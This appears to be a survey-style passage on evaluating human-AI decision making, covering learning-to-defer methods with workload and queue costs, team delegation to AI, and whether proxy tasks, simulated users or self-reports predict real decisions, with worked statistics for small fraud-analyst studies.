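Chow's rule uses only the system's confidence, whereas the basic version of learning to defer sends each case to whoever is most likely to be right. An analyst who is better than everyone else at everything would therefore get every case. Researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, several of whom also worked on the two fraud studies, have built methods that keep within each analyst's workload limit. If two analysts each have time for one more case, these methods can't send both cases to the better analyst.

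| Chance of being right | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst X | 95% | 90% |
| Analyst Y | 90% | 60% |

A system that works through the cases in order gives Case 1 to X and leaves Y with Case 2, so the expected number of right decisions is 1.55. Giving Case 1 to Y and Case 2 to X raises it to 1.80.

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset for testing such methods. It contains bank account applications, decisions by 50 simulated analysts, limits on how many cases each analyst can take, and periods when some analysts are absent. A missed fraud counts almost 19 times as much as a wrongly rejected applicant. The table shows typical losses when all types of analyst are available.

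| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 918 |
| Uncertain cases assigned to analysts at random | about 755 |
| Cases matched to analysts by predicted skill | about 780 |

Matching by skill did worse than random assignment, possibly because the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts were good at catching them. It often did better with teams of simpler simulated analysts, such as those who relied on only a few features.

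*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a later method that did improve on the alternatives. It predicts each analyst's errors, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors within everyone's workload limits. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, whereas most earlier methods needed every analyst's. With teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the baselines. Real analysts may be less predictable, and they may change how they work when a system sends them only difficult cases.

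A limit on workload acts like a higher price. If a senior analyst has time for only two reviews, the system should send the two cases with the largest expected saving, even if ten reviews would each save more than $10. In the MASAI trial, the software similarly reserved the second reading for high-risk scans.

The price can also change from hour to hour. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, replace the fixed labour cost in the threshold rule with the cost of adding one more case to the queue:

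threshold with *b* cases waiting = 1 − (marginal cost of deferral with *b* waiting ÷ error cost)

Suppose the senior analyst clears one case every ten minutes, and each case costs $1 for every ten minutes it waits. A new case with ten ahead of it adds $10 in waiting to the $10 review, even if no cases arrive after it. A $100 sale is then worth escalating only if the chance of fraud is between 6.7% and 75%. With 30 cases waiting, the range narrows to between 13.3% and 50%, and with 54 waiting, the sale is not worth escalating at all. *Queue & AI* (2026) models the same effect for people who check AI drafts, and finds that they should check fewer drafts when the queue is long.

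An evaluation with an empty queue could therefore recommend too much deferral. Saketos and colleagues simulated 50,000 medical questions that a language model could answer or pass to experts. Accounting for the queue made no difference when the experts kept up, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they were slower. Like Amarasinghe and colleagues, Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right.

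They also point out that in their setting the system learns the right answer only for cases it defers. If it initially overestimates its accuracy on some type of question, it stops deferring those questions and never gets the answers that would reveal the mistake. Their method avoids this by assuming the worst about the system's accuracy until there is enough evidence. Researchers studying an organisation's records can have the same problem, and may need experts to check a random sample of the cases that nobody deferred.

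*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) uses a regression discontinuity design as another way to test whether deferral helps. On the fraud desk, transactions that score 499 and 501 should be almost alike, but analysts normally review only the second, so a jump in correct decisions at 500 would show the effect of human review. The result applies only to transactions near the cut-off.

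Organisations can also save an expert's time by deferring only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. Under its rule, a person rates the aspects where human judgements vary in ways that the AI's ratings don't capture, and where that variation helps predict the overall score. On up to 3,408 conference submissions, human input on three aspects predicted the score almost as well as input on all ten. But the researchers used a language model to extract the human ratings from finished reviews, and they expect the predictions to be less accurate in real use. A fraud desk could similarly ask a senior analyst only whether the shipping address looked suspicious.

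### Handing the decision to the AI

Delegating to an AI also has a drawback, because the person gives up the chance to decide. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a quiz tournament where 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents played 24 matches in mixed teams. In one kind of round, an AI could answer without asking its teammates, unless they had muted it for the rest of the game. In the other, the humans gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, and then chose a final answer. The first kind of round yielded 387 delegation decisions, and the second yielded 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt a suggestion.

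The players knew the scoring rule. When an AI answered by itself, a right answer earned ten points, and a wrong one could lose five and barred the whole team from trying again. If the humans would have scored nothing on that question, letting the AI answer was worthwhile when it had more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If they would have earned four points on average, it needed a 60% chance, since

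10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 4 when *p* > 60%

These figures leave out the bonus questions that a right answer also won. An AI's accuracy alone doesn't show whether a team should mute it, because that also depends on how good the humans are.

Eight of the nine teams scored higher by muting their AIs than the researchers estimated they would have with the AIs always active, and they captured 79% of the largest possible gain. The ninth, a strong team, muted its AIs too readily. Teams muted at the best moment only 9% of the time and too late 73% of the time. But the researchers defined the best moment with perfect knowledge of the questions and of how the AI would answer them. A team that waited for a few mistakes before muting an unfamiliar AI may have decided sensibly given what it knew.

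Teams did very well when they could see the AIs' suggestions first. The humans' first answers were right 43% of the time, compared with 59% for a randomly chosen AI and 81% for the final answers. Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.5% of opportunities and failed to adopt a right suggestion in 3.7%. But when one AI agreed with their own wrong answer, they missed the right suggestion 61% of the time. The AIs' stated confidence was little help, since decisions based on it were right only 52% of the time.

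The question writers chose subjects where humans and AIs have different weaknesses, so the teams had more to gain from working together than they might have elsewhere. Players also couldn't decide for each question whether to let an AI answer alone. A fraud analyst who could delegate individual transactions might use the AI more selectively, but would need some idea of which ones it was likely to get right.

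## Whether simpler measures predict real decisions

Many researchers use measures that are simpler than observing real decisions, such as asking people to guess what an AI will answer, testing the AI without users, or asking users whether it helped. These measures are useful only if their results match what happens when people make decisions. A few experiments have checked this by collecting both simpler measures and people's decisions.

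### Guessing the AI's answer

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed online participants 24 pictures of plates of food. The question each time was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, answered and gave as its explanation either four pictures of plates it had classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

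In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 people judged the plates themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation in turn, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Guessing the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI with pictures | 62% | 37% |
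| Trusted the AI with pictures more | 58% | 35% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with pictures | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

Most people who did the proxy task, predicting the AI's answers, preferred the pictures, but their accuracy was the same with either explanation. Most people who made decisions preferred the ingredients, yet they overrode the AI's mistakes more often with the pictures (p = 0.01). Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

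They suspect that the difference comes from attention. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a plate of food they can skip it and accept the recommendation. A small third study fits this account. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which probably made them study the explanations, and eight of them preferred the pictures, as most people had in the proxy task.

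The results are stronger evidence against relying on preferences than against using proxy tasks. A designer who followed the preferences from the decision task would have chosen the explanation that let more mistakes through, as a merchant might have done by trusting the fraud analysts' confidence ratings. A designer who followed the preferences from the proxy task would have chosen the better explanation, but only by luck. The tasks also differed in information and pay, since only the proxy group saw the true fat content, and it earned $2 instead of $5. This single comparison shows that a proxy task can mislead, but not how often that happens.

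### Testing the model without its users

Language models do well on medical exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether they also help patients decide what to do, in a study of 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each. Participants chose among five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions they had considered, which the researchers compared with a list from four other doctors.

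The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and had another language model play the patient in simulated conversations.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the doctors' course of action |
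|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | significantly more often than with a model | about as often as with a model |

Some of the models' knowledge didn't reach people's final answers, for two reasons. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with real people, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message was incomplete, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, people often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. The conditions in people's final answers were correct 39% of the time, little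 better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random.

Neither of the simpler tests, exam questions and simulated patients, would have revealed this. Bean and colleagues matched exam questions to the scenarios and found cases where a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied much less. Their results were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients using GPT-4o chose the right action 10 percentage points more often, real people did so only about three points more often. How often simulated patients named the right conditions had no relationship to how often real people did.

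Even within the experiment, how well people identified conditions didn't predict how well they chose what to do. People using their usual sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with chatbot users, but their choices were no better. Researchers who measured only diagnosis would have concluded that the chatbots made people's decisions worse.

Bean and colleagues offered participants the options that patients have. But their main score counted only exact matches with the doctors' choice, so when the doctors chose an ambulance, travelling to the emergency department and staying at home were equally wrong. A separate analysis showed that people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was.

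The study took place between August and October 2024, and newer models have replaced all three. The newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that. *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a registered trial in China, could show it, because it compares people using DeepSeek with doctors, the model alone and people using a search engine.

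### Feeling faster

Asking users takes even less effort. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked what users said against a randomised trial. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who submitted 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers described each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI on that task.

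The table converts the results to a task that would take an hour without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by experts in economics or machine learning | 37 |
| Forecast by the developers | 46 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 48 |
| Measured | 71 |

The developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The main measurement was also a kind of self-report, because developers recorded their own time on each task, but they had experienced that time, and the researchers had screen recordings to compare it with. To estimate the effect of AI, a developer also has to imagine how long the same task would have taken without it. The developers' forecasts of task times correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6 in both conditions), so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong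 about the difference AI made.

They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or correcting its output. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help.

When the trial allowed AI, developers could also choose not to use it, and did so in about 16% of the recorded cases. Having the option would not have slowed down anyone who could tell when AI would save time. But using AI when it was slower wasn't necessarily a mistake. Some developers found that working with AI took less effort, and because the trial paid $150 an hour, they had no financial reason to choose the faster method.

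The 19% slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who knew their projects very well. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

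The problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, probably partly because pay had been cut to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for four out of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer submits only the six, the trial will find no saving. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments, using fixed tasks, or assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last option would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but might put off even more of those who rely on AI.

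The trial's difficulties make questionnaires more tempting. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean a 67% cut in time. Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the first trial, which measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial involved different people, and value isn't the same as speed. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey.

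### Whether explanations help

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of the experiments that did measure performance. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Both use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

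| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Only 171 of the 1,955 newer results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the −0.35 figure is based on a small and possibly unusual subset.

In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no clear difference to whether people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In the 2026 analysis, studies with explanations showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). Both findings could hold, because the gain over people alone includes the benefit of the AI's answer, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as using a better model. A chatbot's written reasons may also give people facts they can check, unlike a list of influential features. Vaccaro and colleagues call this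 part of the analysis exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

They also found that crowd workers, who are paid to do small online jobs, gained less from AI than other participants. This is another reason to doubt that cheap studies predict the results of professional use, though in this case they would understate the benefit.

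In Buçinca and colleagues' decision task, accuracy was 74% with explanations, 68% with recommendations alone and 46% without AI. The gain from explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but only 19 people saw recommendations alone, and the analysis treated each person's 24 answers as independent. Even with explanations, people were no more accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

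### Checking contracts

In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) looked for language tasks on which explanations could realistically help someone. Of 53 datasets used to study explanations, only four had a real application, realistic inputs, enough difficulty, more than a low risk of harm and no obvious quality problems. For their experiment, they chose one in which people decide whether a confidentiality agreement supports a claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

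The participants had legal or administrative training. Each made up to six decisions, with seven minutes for each one. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall.

| What participants had | F1 points below the model alone | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 17.0 | 76% | 28% |
| Also a role to play and an "I don't know" option | 18.5 | 77% | 14% |
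| Also feedback after each decision | 10.7 | 84% | 27% |
| Also highlighted words | 9.6 | 87% | 15% |
| Influential training examples instead of highlights | 10.0 | 86% | 15% |

The two kinds of explanation should be compared with the feedback row, because participants who saw explanations also got feedback. Explanations narrowed the gap with the model by about one point at most. People also corrected fewer of the model's mistakes when they had explanations, but the difference is only about three answers, since each condition had about 220 answers and the model was wrong about 11% of the time.

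Participants chose "I don't know" at most 3.3% of the time. The researchers added the option because people at work can put off a decision when they are unsure. To prevent overuse, they showed participants an invented work record in which a superior sometimes asked them to choose it less. The low rate therefore partly reflects that pressure. Unlike escalation on the fraud desk, the option didn't pass the case to anyone who could resolve it.

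Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues then considered letting the model decide most cases and deferring the rest to people. The model was wrong on 237 of 2,091 test cases, or 11.3%. They assumed a perfect deferral system that would pass on exactly these cases. On 73 such cases, participants had an F1 score of 34.2%, so the researchers estimated the team's performance as

88.7% × 100% + 11.3% × 34.2% = 92.6%

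With deferral, accuracy is 13.9 points higher than that of the best team in which people made every decision, and people would spend about 14 hours instead of 123. But the model alone gets 88.7% right, so deferral adds only 3.9 points, or about 81 correct answers. People would spend roughly ten minutes for each extra correct answer.

The formula also mixes F1 scores with shares of cases, so the result is approximate. The assumption of perfect deferral is a bigger problem. If a system deferred only the cases the model got wrong, each deferral would rule out one of the three possible answers, and picking at random between the other two would be right half of the time, without any expert. The researchers' best deferral system caught only 30% of the model's mistakes. If it never deferred a correct answer, and people did as well on the cases it caught, the same calculation would give 89.9%. Adding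 highlighted words to the input of two deferral systems made them catch fewer mistakes.

People may have done better on the deferred cases than their score suggests. One researcher rechecked 29 of them and changed the official answer in 11, which raised participants' F1 score on that set from 34.9% to 79.4%. The recheck favoured participants, because the researcher changed an answer only when the participant's reasoning was convincing. Still, the cases a model gets wrong are likely to include many with doubtful official answers, which is a problem for any study that scores deferral.

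### When the AI doesn't know that it is wrong

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested deferral on a much wider range of questions. They gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants 1,886 items on general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception. On the 952 items in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between them, based on how confident each was, scored 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four questions, and the researchers calculate that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

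People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have reached only about 78% accuracy. The actual rule scored far lower because the AI was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception items, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers also tried to help people with the 191 questions on which the AI was least confident. Participants saw the AI's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 of these questions used for testing, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, less than one question lower. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right (p = 0.006), but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which wasn't significant. People mostly gained by adopting the AI's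 correct answers, and using the AI's answers alone would have been about as accurate. No group saw the two answers without explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped.

Another approach was to break each question into smaller ones and give people the parts the AI was unsure about. On the low-confidence questions, this helped with long documents (25 points) and looking up facts (10 points). It failed completely on deception. For example, given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced questions about gardening and none about whether the other system was behaving suspiciously.

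### Where assistance did help

AI assistance can help a great deal when it provides information that the person lacks and can use. In the randomised trial in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a language model gave the correct diagnosis as their top choice 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. On a case of a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Bean and colleagues' participants also had access to models that could give the right answers, but medical students have learned which findings matter and may be better at recognising a plausible diagnosis. But the students only had to name a disease, and the UK experiment shows that naming the right condition and choosing the right action are different skills.

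In some experiments, people with AI beat both people alone and AI alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) used a standard ordering algorithm as the starting point in every condition. When a language model adjusted the algorithm's recommendation and a person then made the final decision, the average score was 0.534. The better of the person and the language model, each adjusting the recommendation alone, averaged 0.484, so the team scored about 10% higher. A person who partly agrees with the model can move an order quantity part of the way towards its suggestion, whereas a contract reviewer has to choose one of three labels.

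*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) examined the weakness that limited Xu and colleagues' rule. It compared AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this with the AUC, here the probability that an AI is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. Each 0.1 increase in the AUC went with a gain of about two percentage points over the better of the person and the AI. Two equally accurate AIs can therefore differ in how much they help the people who use them.

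Explanations seem to help more when people can check them. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the AI once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who looked at the AI's four pictures of similar plates could see the error. A fraud analyst who sees a red line beside a shipping address has no comparable way to tell whether the model is wrong.

People can also learn over time when to believe an AI, if they find out whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked how many of the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis allowed this. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. By their count, only 10 of the 74 studies had any conditions with such feedback.

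| Conditions with explanations | Results | *g* against the better of people and AI | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. But the positive estimate comes from only 24 results, its interval includes zero, and none of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. The contract study gives some evidence that feedback itself helps, since people followed the model's correct answers more often once they had feedback, but explanations added little.

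The fraud analysts worked without the feedback they normally learn from, so the experiments may have missed a benefit that would appear after weeks of use. Researchers could test this by having analysts review blocks of past transactions with and without explanations, and telling them the true outcomes after only some blocks.

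## What a study with few experts can establish

Each arm of the second fraud study had 500 transactions, about 75 of them fraudulent, and recall depends only on the fraudulent ones. Recall fell from 49.3% with the score to 38.4% when TreeSHAP explanations were added. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size, though the harm would be serious if the explanations caused it.

The standard error of a difference describes how much it would typically vary if researchers repeated the experiment with new transactions. For two recall rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* frauds in each arm, it is

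√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*] = √[(0.493 × 0.507 + 0.384 × 0.616) ÷ 75] ≈ 0.08

or 8 percentage points. The observed fall of 10.9 points is only 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 5.

The true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 22 points, for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If TreeSHAP lowered recall by 11 points, a study of this size would miss the effect almost three times out of four. Detecting it reliably would require about 320 frauds in each arm, which means about 2,100 transactions.

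Amarasinghe and colleagues also combined the three explanation arms into one. The combined arm has about 225 frauds, but the score-only arm still has 75, so the standard error falls only to 6.6 points and the ten-point gap in recall still isn't significant (p ≈ 0.13). Researchers who compare several arms with the same control should put extra cases in the control.

### Why dollars are noisier than errors

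One wrong decision in 500 changes accuracy by 0.2 points, but its effect on Percent Dollar Regret (PDR) depends on the size of the sale. If the 425 honest sales in an arm average $100, perfect decisions would be worth $170,000 under the study's values. Approving a single $2,000 fraud would then cost $6,000 and raise PDR by 3.5 points, which is more than the entire 0.8-point difference between the score-only and TreeSHAP arms.

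When sizes vary, a few large transactions dominate the result, and the sample is in effect smaller than it looks:

effective number = (sum of sizes)² ÷ (sum of squared sizes)

If nine in ten frauds are worth $100 and the rest are worth $2,000, researchers learn roughly as much from 75 frauds as they would from 15 frauds of equal size. This assumes that analysts are equally likely to miss large and small frauds.

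*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* recalculates the analysts' PDR with 90% confidence intervals. PDR was 9.2% (6.8% to 11.2%) with the score alone and 9.7% (7.8% to 11.6%) with TreeSHAP. These intervals imply a standard error of about 1.8 points for the difference, so an explanation would have to cut PDR by about five points, more than half of the total loss, before a study of this size could reliably detect the improvement.

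The batches of transactions differed too. The fraud model's decisions don't depend on any explanation, yet its PDR when used alone was 10.2% on the transactions from the TreeInterpreter arm and 16.4% on those from the LIME arm. The analysts' poor result with LIME may therefore reflect a costlier batch of transactions.

### When "no significant benefit" means no benefit

Amarasinghe and colleagues accurately report finding no evidence that the explanations were useful. They also write that the explanations did not improve the analysts' performance, which is a stronger claim. A non-significant result can mean that the effect is tiny or that the study was too small to measure it.

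The merchant can use a confidence interval to distinguish these cases if it first decides on the smallest improvement worth having. Suppose it needs PDR to fall by at least one point to cover the cost of the software and the analysts' extra time.

| 95% interval for the reduction in PDR | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 4 points | Worth adopting |
| 0.2 to 0.8 points | A real benefit, but too small |
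| −2 to 0.5 points | No worthwhile benefit |
| −4 to 3 points | Unresolved |

The last row is roughly the result for TreeSHAP. The study suggests that a reduction of more than three points is unlikely, so a merchant that needed a five-point reduction could reject TreeSHAP, but a merchant that needed one point would need more evidence.

Researchers would need about 12,000 transactions in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point reduction. That would take each of the three analysts about 50 hours per arm, which is a lot for a special experiment but more manageable as part of their normal work. About 34,000 transactions fell outside the automatic decisions in the eight weeks the study's dataset covers, so the desk could handle two such arms in about six weeks. The merchant would have to randomise which screen appeared with each transaction, and it might never learn whether some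 of the declined transactions were fraudulent.

### Three analysts, many transactions

The researchers randomised transactions rather than analysts, and every analyst worked with every screen, so a fast or careful analyst affects all the arms alike. If each analyst had used a different screen, the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the screen from the skill of the analyst. This is a good design for a merchant that wants to know whether explanations help its current team, because the three analysts are the whole team.

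A study of three fraud analysts provides much less evidence about other analysts than about those three. Suppose researchers could measure the effect of an explanation on each analyst perfectly, and found that recall rose by 10 points for one, rose by 2 for another and fell by 6 for the third. The average effect for this team is exactly +2. If the three are a random sample of fraud analysts, the 95% interval for the average effect on all analysts runs from −18 to +22. Another million transactions wouldn't narrow that interval, because the uncertainty comes from having studied only three people.

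The study's regressions allow for one analyst being slower than another, but they can't show how an explanation would affect someone other than the three analysts studied. Even separate estimates for those three would be very rough. Each analyst saw about 25 frauds per arm, so the standard error for one person's change in recall is about 14 percentage points.

### Rotating the order

Suppose practice raises accuracy by two points from one block of transactions to the next, and explanations do nothing. If everyone sees the score first and explanations second, as in the fraud studies, the explanations appear to add two points. In a crossover design, people work through the same conditions in different orders. Explanations then appear to add two points for those who start with the score and subtract two for those who start with explanations, so the average effect is zero.

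Three analysts can rotate through three screens like this:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst X | Data only | Score | Explanation |
| Analyst Y | Score | Explanation | Data only |
| Analyst Z | Explanation | Data only | Score |

Every screen appears once in each block and once with each analyst, so practice or fatigue that builds steadily affects all three screens equally. But the score screen always comes right after the data-only screen, so any habit that carries over still biases the comparison. A second round with each analyst's order reversed fixes this, because each screen then follows both others equally often. Researchers can also discard the first few decisions in each block as a warm-up.

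The crossover will understate the benefit of explanations if they teach analysts something that lasts. For example, an analyst who learns from them to check shipping addresses more carefully will keep doing so without them. Researchers need separate groups of people to measure a lasting effect, and three analysts are too few for that.

Rotation also allows every arm to use the same transactions. One analyst sees a transaction with the score, another sees it with the explanation, and nobody sees it twice. A $2,000 fraud then appears in both arms, so one explanation can't look worse than another just because its batch contained more expensive frauds.

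### Screening explanations with simulated analysts

Simulated user evaluations (SimEvals), in which a machine-learning model replaces the user, could save scarce expert time if their results match people's. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, checked this on three tasks. In one, participants had to say whether increasing a particular feature would raise a model's output. Each group had 20 online workers. (A GAM, or generalised additive model, is a readable model that adds up a separate effect for each feature.)

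| Explanation | SimEval accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The SimEval correctly identified LIME as the best, by a wide margin in both columns. It ranked the other three in the reverse of the order found with people, but those differences were small and, for people, not significant. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that small differences between SimEvals may not carry over to people. Their three tasks were also all about understanding a model, such as predicting its output or finding a fault in its training data, and none required a decision like the fraud analysts'.

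*A Case Study* performs that test. It trained its SimEvals on 1,000 transactions per explanation method, then applied them to the 500 that the analysts had seen in the matching arm.

| Arm | PDR of the fraud model alone | PDR of the SimEval | PDR of the analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

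No explanation method was significantly better than the score alone, either for the SimEvals or for the analysts. *A Case Study* presents this as initial evidence in favour of SimEvals, but two inconclusive results can agree just because both samples are small. LIME came last for both, but the fraud model also did worst on the LIME transactions, so the agreement could be due to those transactions rather than LIME. On individual transactions, the SimEvals predicted the analysts' decisions with an AUC of about 0.7, no better than the fraud score did.

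Researchers could easily remove the batch problem by testing every SimEval on the same transactions, since a simulated analyst doesn't remember earlier cases. A deeper problem would remain, because Guo and colleagues proved that an ideal decision-maker who has the transaction and the score learns nothing from the explanation. Any advantage in a SimEval therefore depends on how its model learns, and an analyst may learn differently.

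SimEvals may be more useful for suggesting new designs. With TreeInterpreter, a SimEval that had only the score and six listed features did about as well as one that also had the full transaction (7.2% against 7.1%). Analysts might therefore be able to work faster from a much shorter screen, and researchers could test this with people.

### Language models as participants

A language model can answer from the same instructions given to a person, without special training for each task. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) tried seven models in place of the participants in a study of two kinds of explanation. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but their results varied.

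In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 newer models on five studies. In the study closest to AI-assisted decisions, people guessed someone's income with no AI, with AI advice plus highlighted features, or with AI advice plus similar examples. People did best with examples and worst with highlighted features. All 14 models' rankings of the three conditions correlated positively with the human ranking, but only four matched it exactly, and a random ranking would match one time in six.

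Kenny and colleagues also explain that a model may overestimate people's accuracy in every condition and still rank the conditions correctly, provided its errors are similar across them. If people score 62% and 60% in two conditions and the model predicts 65% and 68%, its errors of 3 and 8 points differ by 5 points, which is more than the 2-point gap between people's scores, so the model reverses the order. Language models are therefore most dependable when people's accuracy differs widely between conditions, when a small human study would also be enough.

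A very capable model can be a poor stand-in for someone who needs help. When Kenny and colleagues tried a second version of the reliance study, in which participants classified short biographies, the models did so well unaided that advice could barely improve their answers. Running a model more often doesn't solve this, because it makes the model's own ranking more stable whether or not people would agree with it.

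Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared language models with people on a decision that offered a real alternative to accepting an AI's answer. In the original study, 50 people saw a question and the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. For confidently worded answers about college mathematics, people relied on the AI 90% of the time. Mistral Small, the model closest to people in the main comparison, did so 43% of the time.

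Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the human study would give an error of about 3.5. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the leading models might do better. But *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) replayed 12 human studies and found that larger models didn't reliably match people better.

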